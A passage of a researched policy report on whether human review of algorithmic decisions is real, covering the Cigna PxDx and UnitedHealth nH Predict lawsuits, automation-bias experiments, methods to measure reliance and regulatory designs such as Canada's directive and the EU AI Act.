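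Former executives said the system saved money because an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, Cigna would lose money by denying those claims instead of paying them.

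For small claims, strict enforcement of a review requirement might lead insurers to pay more claims rather than review them more carefully. Patients with justified claims would benefit, but insurers would also pay for some unnecessary tests. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that everyone gains when insurers deny unneeded care and costs fall.

### A doctor who only pushes the button

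Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. At that stage, the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so most of the order concerns what the law requires rather than what Cigna did.

California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors approved or denied the claims. The court disagreed because, on the alleged facts, the algorithm made the denials, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it. The patients' insurance plans also promised that a medical director would decide. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper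 claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that the judge found Cigna could not read this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The law firm Reed Smith considers this effectively a ruling on the merits of the claim that Cigna breached its duties to plan members.

The court therefore treated nominal review as a violation, even though the part of the statute it applied does not define review. Its reasoning also matters for other states. Federal law overrides many state rules on employers' health plans, but the court held that this requirement survives as a regulation of insurance. Such state laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves instead of buying insurance.

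Proving that a particular denial went through PxDx was harder. Cigna produced evidence that patients receive a separate letter after a PxDx denial and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the court dismissed their claims about the use of PxDx. A fourth plaintiff received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but says he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's article, about five years after his denial.

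No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims as the patients allege. According to *Joint Stipulation* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026), which lawyers for both sides filed in August, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The lawyers proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

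In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and it has said publicly that PxDx does not use AI. That argument could help under a law that applies only when an insurer uses certain technology. It matters less under a law that specifies who must make the decision, because neither software nor a paper list is a licensed doctor.

### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

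The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing home stays for patients leaving hospital. Its nH Predict tool estimates how long each patient will need to stay by comparing them with about six million other patients in a database.

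STAT, a health news outlet, began reporting on the tool in March 2023. Its first article, which appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' page about the series (*Finalist*), describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, one of the companies besides UnitedHealth that naviHealth served. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and advocates in several states had noticed the same match between the predicted discharge date and the end of coverage.

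STAT later reported that naviHealth pressed its staff to keep to the predictions. *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the series, says that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days and that employees who departed from the projections risked dismissal. These are journalists' findings from documents and interviews, and no court has tested them.

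A target like this would leave very little room for judgment. Suppose a care coordinator has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. The predictions total 340 days, and 1 per cent of that is 3.4 days. If one patient needs another two weeks, the coordinator misses the target unless other patients leave early. Even without automation bias, a coordinator who thinks the prediction is wrong may follow it because they could lose their job for disagreeing.

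UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. It states that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, physicians who decide each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The memorandum does not give the number of referrals, but if each coordinator referred two cases a day, each physician would have about 15 minutes per case, so the staffing figures alone do not suggest batch approval.

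But the memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs nursing home care. The tool could therefore affect a denial even if the physician who makes it never sees the prediction. A patient first reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage a week earlier than one first reviewed on day 24. If STAT's account of the targets is also right, they put pressure on the coordinators who choose when to refer a case, but may put none on the physicians who sign the denials.

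### What the Minnesota court has and has not decided

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 together with other patients and families. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's statement in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions.

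The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The company must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board, but not nH Predict's source code or data. The court expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

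The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth adopted the company and the tool together, the increase does not show whether the predictions or naviHealth's stricter management caused it.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class. The court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

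### Who appeals, and what reversals show

The lawsuit's best-known figure is a 90 per cent "error rate" for nH Predict. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that this is the alleged share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or an outside body reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Kind of figure |
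|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, PxDx | 5% | Not given | Company's internal estimate |
| UnitedHealth, nH Predict | 0.2% | 90% | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| All Medicare Advantage requests for prior approval, 2023 | About 12% | More than 80% | Industry-wide count, as Potter reports |

By the lawsuit's figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would remain untested. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be far below 90 per cent. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some of them have strong cases too.

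Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have documented. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. He is a doctor, and few patients would have persisted for so long over $350. If patients appeal 5 per cent of denials and win every time, the insurer still avoids paying the other 95 per cent of the claims.

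### What the newer rules ask of the reviewer

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), which took effect on 1 January 2025, applies to insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The act covers reviews both before and after treatment. Because it also covers "other software", Cigna's argument about the word "algorithm" is largely irrelevant.

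The act also forbids software from basing its determination solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers must disclose in their written policies how they use and oversee the software, which state regulators may inspect. But the act does not require insurers to record which files the doctor opened or how long the review took.

Other states have passed similar laws with different emphases:

- Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually and to use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
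- Texas forbids automated systems from making a denial even in part, and lets its insurance commissioner inspect their use at any time.
- Maryland requires insurers to report whether they used such software in their denials, and lets its commissioner audit it.
- Washington's 2026 law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit, according to Khan's survey.

State laws like these have little effect on Medicare Advantage, where federal rules take priority. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, added that insurers may use an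 algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone.

CMS can audit insurers' decisions, but patients get much less information about them. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, nursing home patients receive a notice when their coverage is ending, and a detailed explanation only if they appeal. In late 2024, CMS proposed further rules on insurers' use of AI, but it left them out of the final regulations in April 2025.

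### Batch approval and pressure on staff

Batch approval as ProPublica described it would break the California and Arizona laws and the Medicare rule, because a doctor who never opens a file cannot consider the patient's history or review the case individually. The effect of Washington's requirement, as Khan describes it, is less certain because it depends on what counts as a review. A court could follow the California judge and reject a signature given after 1.2 seconds, but it might accept one given after two minutes.

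Regulators would still need evidence of what the doctors did. The figure of 1.2 seconds came from records that Cigna kept for its own purposes, and an insurer could stop keeping them. A doctor's name on a denial letter proves little, since van Terheyden's letter had one.

The newer rules do less about workplace targets. California's act and the Medicare requirements regulate the decision to deny care, which a coordinator under pressure to match a prediction does not make. The coordinator chooses when to send the file to a physician, who may then consider every document and honestly conclude that the patient can go home. A physician under pressure could read the whole file and still decide too quickly or too strictly.

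A 1 per cent target would appear in staff evaluations and managers' emails, so California's regulators could inspect nH Predict's code without finding it. The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce such evaluation records, but only after more than two years of litigation.

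## Does human review change the outcome, and can reliance be measured?

Records can show that a reviewer opened a file and how long she spent on it, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake in the software's output. Laws that exempt reviewed decisions assume that people notice such mistakes often enough to matter. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green of the University of Michigan checked this assumption against published research and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts it.

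### Green's objections and the replies

Twenty of the policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Meaningful involvement usually means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that these conditions either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve. People who can override an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the algorithm's output.

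Green also argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools without correcting them. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence before it because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use a score that can't change any.

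Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before adopting it.

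Oversight can serve purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the EU's AI Act, notes that specialists often see the aim of oversight as preserving human autonomy. A rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to consider her case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But these purposes don't justify exempting reviewed decisions from a bias audit, because the exemption makes sense only if reviewers catch what the audit would have found.

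Baum and Laux suggest another reply to Green by distinguishing a person's position in a process from the capacity to intervene effectively. On their account, an agency that appoints a reviewer without the necessary preparation has not yet provided oversight, so its failures are weak evidence about oversight itself. This answers only part of Green's case, because some of his evidence concerns trained professionals with full authority.

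The evidence is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also says it is an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. Sargeant and colleagues, for example, would rather show reviewers an uncertain prediction with a warning flag than withhold it, but they say it is unclear whether the flag improves decisions.

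### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four had work histories of similar quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose that person. They also controlled the racial preferences of the simulated AI that recommended candidates.

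The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates, based on 1,526 scenarios.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates only | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was milder, at levels the researchers had measured in real language models, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did. People who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they were without AI. So a recruiter who sincerely tells an investigator that a score hardly mattered may be wrong.

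The experiment shows more clearly that the AI influenced participants than that they failed to catch its errors. The four candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. The participants were also online volunteers, most with little or no hiring experience.

Professionals in a European experiment followed AI advice much less. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which a team led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well at adding numbers or had repaid more of a loan. A third of the participants had no AI, a third had a "fair"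 AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

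Even this weak influence passed on the AI's bias. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data support the more limited claim that the fair AI neither stopped people from discriminating nor helped them to do so, because these preferences affected choices to the same extent with and without AI.

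The difference between the two experiments may come from the choices participants faced. The American participants had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. The European participants compared people who differed in age, income, education and interview score, and had already said which of these factors they cared about. An employer therefore can't assume that its recruiters follow a score as closely, or as loosely, as the participants in either study.

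### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, but for half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

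*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that one group of physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the other scored 84.9 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The lower-scoring group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

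Part of this gap comes from losing good advice, because the other group received correct recommendations for all six patients. A third group without AI would have shown how much harm the errors did on their own. An experiment with 223 health professionals included this baseline, and incorrect AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

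Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but many experienced reviewers' judgements still suffer. *Augmentation or erosion*, another review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system.

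*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined whether citations help doctors judge advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

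The physicians' reactions depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support the model's answer.

| What the physician did | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a wrong answer for the model's correct one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The FDA's exemption assumes that a doctor can check a recommendation against the material behind it. In this study, doctors were most likely to accept wrong advice when they had looked at its sources and found them convincing. The researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so a persuasive wrong answer might have both changed doctors' minds and made its sources look better.

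Explanations have a similar limit. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Most of these experiments used simulated tools or older models. Current models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers do not necessarily catch a larger share of them.

### Good advice that people reject

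Reviewers also often fail to use correct AI advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 helped little, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources. In the dermatology study, physicians whose first answer was wrong did not adopt the model's correct answer in about 36 per cent of cases. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75 per cent of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even when told it is more accurate.

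A randomised trial of a chatbot in real clinics suggests that laboratory studies may exaggerate over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's content wholesale. But the analysis did not test doctors with deliberately wrong advice, so it does not show that they would have caught a serious error.

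Override rates from public agencies are hard to find. The field evidence Green cites dates from 2021 or earlier and mostly concerns the direction of overrides. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

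### Why a low override rate proves little

If reviewers rarely overturn an AI tool's outputs, either the tool is accurate or nobody is checking it. Suppose a lender's tool recommends approval or refusal in 10,000 cases and is wrong in 200. A careful reviewer overturns 200 outputs, of which 150 were wrong and 50 were correct. A careless reviewer who wants to look independent also overturns 200, but chooses them at random and on average corrects only four errors.

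| Reviewer | Tool's errors | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 200 | 2% | 100 |
| Overturns outputs at random | 200 | 2% | 392 |
| Approves everything | 200 | 0% | 200 |
| Careful, with a worse tool | 1,000 | 8% | 296 |

The careful and careless reviewers have the same override rate, although the careful one halves the number of errors and the careless one nearly doubles it. The careful reviewer's override rate quadruples when the tool gets worse, even though she is no more attentive. An investigator therefore needs an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong to learn anything from an override rate. If the lender knows that its tool makes 200 errors and its staff have overturned nothing, the staff are missing all 200.

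Under European and British guidance, routine agreement with a system counts against an organisation. A firm might therefore overturn outputs at random to raise its override rate, which would harm the people it makes decisions about. Green advises agencies to improve or abandon a tool that needs many overrides.

### Changing the output and holding the case fixed

An investigator can measure reliance more directly by asking how often the final decision would change if the output changed and everything else about the case stayed the same. For a tool that recommends approval or refusal:

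*influence = chance of refusal when the output is "refuse" − chance of refusal when the output is "approve"*

Influence is 0 if the output makes no difference and 100 percentage points if it always settles the decision. It differs from effective weight, which is how much a factor explains across a whole pool of applicants. Lawmakers would still have to choose how much influence makes an output decisive.

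The investigator shows each version to a random half of the reviewers, or divides similar cases between the two versions at random, because a reviewer who saw both versions of a case would remember her first decision. The difference in refusal rates then estimates the tool's influence, as long as reviewers do not react by doing the opposite of what it recommends.

The résumé experiment used this design. For high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates 90 per cent of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates and 9 per cent of the time when it recommended only non-white ones, so the AI's recommendations shifted their choices by about 81 percentage points. For low-status jobs, the shift was about 71 points.

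Agreement with an output can greatly overstate its influence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if they could not. The doctors who could not see it presumably made the same mistake because the symptoms were misleading.

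The visible suggestion therefore seems to account for about 17 of the 56 points, but the study was too small to rule out chance (P = 0.09). At least one author lists the company that makes the assistant as an affiliation.

### A test with planted errors

Suppose an auditor wants to test the reviewers at a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a year. She takes 200 closed applications that three experienced loan officers agree the lender should approve, changes the names and dates, and mixes them into the normal queue. For 100 of them, chosen at random, the reviewers see the output "approve". For the other 100, she changes the output to "refuse".

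The reviewers refuse 4 of the first 100 and 64 of the second. The output's influence on these cases is 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The reviewers catch 36 of the 100 planted errors. Since the applications are closed, no customer loses a loan.

The two figures are relevant to different legal questions. Influence measures how far the lender relies on the output, which determines whether a reliance trigger applies. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch shows whether their review is meaningful. High influence is not a fault in itself, since a reviewer should usually follow an accurate tool. Ideally, she would follow the tool when it is right and reject its output when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues measure these two abilities separately.

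The test can also cover decisions that nobody reviews. In the earlier example of recruiters who read only the top 30 of 500 ranked applications, an auditor could place an excellent application at rank 200 and see whether anyone opens it.

At 15 minutes a case and $40 an hour, the reviewers' time costs $2,000 and the three loan officers' time costs $6,000. The $8,000 total is small compared with the $100,000 annual cost of meaningful review in the earlier comparison. A small employer would find the test harder, because with only 20 planted errors, the margin of error on the share caught would be about 21 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish mediocre review from good review.

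An organisation that runs its own test can make it easy by planting absurd errors or warning staff in advance. Reviewers may also recognise the test cases and relax once they have passed. An outside auditor who spreads the cases over a year would reduce both problems. Spreading them out would also make errors about as rare as they are in practice. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, and in the Pakistan trial they were wrong for three of six patients. But a firm that claims exemption has little incentive to invite such an auditor, for the same reason that it may avoid calculating a score's effective weight.

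### Cheaper checks

The table compares the planted-error test with three other methods, at the same hourly rate and for the same 10,000 decisions.

| Method | What it detects | Cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Reviewers who follow wrong outputs | $8,000 for 200 cases | Plant obvious errors or warn staff |
| Judging before seeing the output | Outputs that change a reviewer's mind | $3,000 for 300 cases, $100,000 for all | Look at the output first, or enter a token judgment |
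| Time per case | Reviews too short to be real | Little, if the software keeps logs | Leave files open on the screen |
| Sampled second review | Errors that got past the first reviewer | $3,000 for 300 cases | Show the second reviewer the first decision |

Green considers having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer one of the more promising ways to improve decisions. It also leaves a dated record of their judgment, but it does not stop them from deferring to the AI afterwards. The dermatologists all recorded their own answers first, yet they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which the model was wrong. Reviewers who judge first can still benefit from AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion.

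Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect, and a very short average, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, can be strong evidence that reviewers did not assess each case. Longer times are much weaker evidence that they did. The people who screened résumés had about a minute for each qualified candidate and still followed the AI closely. In the Spanish study, consultations took 10.7 per cent longer with AI, while agreement with its wrong suggestions appeared to rise. A minimum review time would therefore prevent batch approval but might not reduce automation bias.

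A second reviewer who sees neither the output nor the first decision can find kinds of mistakes that no auditor thought to plant. But real errors are rare. If the tool is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a random sample of 300 contains about six errors, and the first reviewer may already have corrected some of them. Six cases are too few to show how well that reviewer catches errors. The two reviewers may also share blind spots and agree on the wrong answer.

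### Whether the law causes the over-reliance

None of these experiments varied the legal rule, and few studies have. Participants followed bad advice even though their review could not earn anyone a legal exemption. Poor review at a company is therefore weak evidence that the company is trying to avoid a law, and repealing a reliance trigger would not by itself make reviewers more attentive.

The experiments also can't show how much worse review becomes when an employer profits from doing it cheaply. Volunteers in a study have no manager tracking their speed, unlike Cigna's doctors. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the European professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If that attitude is common, an employer's instructions could matter more than a reviewer's skill, but 13 volunteers can't establish this.

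Field evidence has the opposite weakness. The New York City studies counted the audits and notices that employers published, but did not measure how recruiters used the scores. The Cigna records show how fast one company's doctors worked, but include no similar insurer under a different rule for comparison.

Researchers could fill part of this gap by giving managers the same tool, cases and budget, and telling a random half that human review would exempt them from an audit. The managers would decide how much time to give their reviewers, and the researchers would use planted errors to test whether the exemption made the review worse. Comparing real employers in California and Colorado after January 2027 would be more realistic but harder to interpret, because the two states' laws differ in many other ways. Employers with more to hide would also be less likely to take part.

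## What the cases share, and rule designs that weaken the incentive

Nobody has yet run that experiment, so the best available evidence comes from comparing the fields where these rules apply or soon will.

| Rule | What triggers the duties | Who classifies | What review must include | What the organisation must record | Who can check | Evidence of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | Output ranks first, stands alone or overrules other conclusions | Employer | No requirement | Audit results, if covered | City agency, mostly after complaints | Auditors and lawyers describe clients that considered themselves exempt |
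| California privacy regulations, from 2027 | No qualified person reviews the output | Business | Understanding, analysis and power to change the result | Risk assessment, if covered | State privacy agency | None yet |
| Colorado act, from 2027 | Output materially influences the decision | Deployer | On appeal: training, authority and primary evidence | System versions and changes, if covered | Attorney general | None yet |
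| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision is "solely" automated | Company | Authority, competence and all relevant data | Proof of compliance in general | Regulators and courts | Uber failed to prove its review |
| GDPR, credit scores | Lender "draws strongly" on the score | Agency and lender | As above | In Germany, the data, criteria and weights behind the score | Regulators and courts | Lawyers advise lenders on avoiding a "determining role" |
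| US credit law | Lender refuses, whoever decides | No reliance test to apply | No requirement | Application and notice | Federal examiners | Vague reasons, but no escape from the duty |
| FDA software exemption | Doctor cannot check the advice, or the developer intends primary reliance | Developer | An opportunity to check | Sources and methods, shown to the doctor | FDA | One report of diluted advice, without figures |
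| Health insurance laws | Insurer denies care on medical grounds | No reliance test in most of these laws | A qualified professional who considers the patient's history | No record of time spent or files opened | State regulators, Medicare and courts | Cigna's records show 1.2 seconds per denial |

Nominal review is best documented at Cigna, although the company disputes the reporting and no court has ruled on the facts. The Uber judgment is weaker evidence, because a company with real review but poor records could also have lost. At UnitedHealth, nominal review by physicians is only an allegation, since the journalists' evidence concerns pressure on the staff who refer cases to the physicians.

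Employers in New York City are better described as staying silent about how much weight they gave AI outputs. According to the auditors and lawyers, they cancelled audits without adding even nominal reviewers. European lenders take a similar position when they call a credit score one factor among many.

The clearest case of nominal review therefore comes from a field where the law requires a doctor to decide, and the clearest case of silence from one where the law exempts less influential outputs. This makes economic sense, because an insurer that needs a doctor's signature can save money only by spending less on each signature, while an employer that can escape a duty by describing its process differently doesn't have to pay for a signature at all. But the pattern may also reflect what outsiders could see, since reporters obtained Cigna's internal records and nobody has obtained the equivalent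 from New York employers.

In all these fields, the organisation holds most of the evidence about how much it relied on the AI output, so the result often depends on who has to produce that evidence. The drivers in Amsterdam won because Uber had the burden of proving its human review. Each design below shifts that burden, makes the evidence easier to check, or makes the degree of reliance matter less.

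### Duties that follow the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, sets duties for federal departments according to how much a decision could affect people. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from the directive.

Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The score places the system on one of four levels. Level I decisions have little effect and are easy to reverse. Level IV decisions have very serious effects that may be irreversible. At Levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the requirements for explanation, expert review and senior approval are stricter.

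This design removes the incentive to understate reliance on the system's output, but creates an incentive to understate the stakes. The department answers the questionnaire itself, and a small change in the score can move a system to a different level. A system that scores 55 per cent of the maximum falls into Level III, which begins at 51. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards, it may deduct 15 per cent from the score, which moves the system into Level II and removes the need for a human decision. The deduction may be a fair reward for good safeguards, but it also gives the department a reason to describe them generously.

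Outsiders can still judge the stakes of a decision more easily than how much an official relied on the AI output. They can see that a program helps decide immigration applications, and a lawyer does not need to know what an official was thinking to argue that such decisions are hard to reverse. But a minor tool in an important process may be subject to duties designed for the whole process. The directive also binds only government bodies, which do not lose customers or profits by complying, so its record is weak evidence of how private firms would respond.

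### The EU AI Act's presumption of coverage

The European Union's AI Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, dismissal, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and access to public benefits. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk unless its developer (the "provider" in the act) can justify an exemption under Article 6(3). High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight.

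The exemption is itself a reliance test. It covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It applies where the developer intends the system to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications;
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
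- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the finding;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work or their financial situation, never qualifies for the exemption. The product that the two New York employers used to score applicants from 0 to 100 does this. In the EU, its developer could not claim the exemption even if every employer promised to give the score only 5 per cent of the weight.

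Under Article 6(4), a developer that claims the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. It must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities on request. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and fine the developer if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

Staying silent therefore works against the developer in the EU, whereas it helps the employer in New York. The New York researchers also could not tell an employer without a tool from one that had declared its tool exempt. The EU register partly addresses this problem, because researchers will be able to list the recruitment products whose developers claim exemption, though not the employers that use them.

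The presumption could fail in at least two ways. Authorities might never ask for the assessments, in which case a developer could file a weak one at little risk. The word "preparatory" can also be read broadly. As with Colorado's exclusion for summarising tools, the developer of a program that summarises job applications could claim exemption even if the summaries leave out an applicant's best job.

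The act also keeps one reliance condition for deployers. A person may demand an explanation of a decision only if the deployer based it on a high-risk system's output. An employer could still answer that it based its decision on something else.

### The 2026 amendment and the draft guidelines

In July 2026, before most of these duties had begun, the EU amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). This law is separate from the unfinished proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission had wanted to abolish registration for exempted systems. Legislators kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced the information developers must enter.

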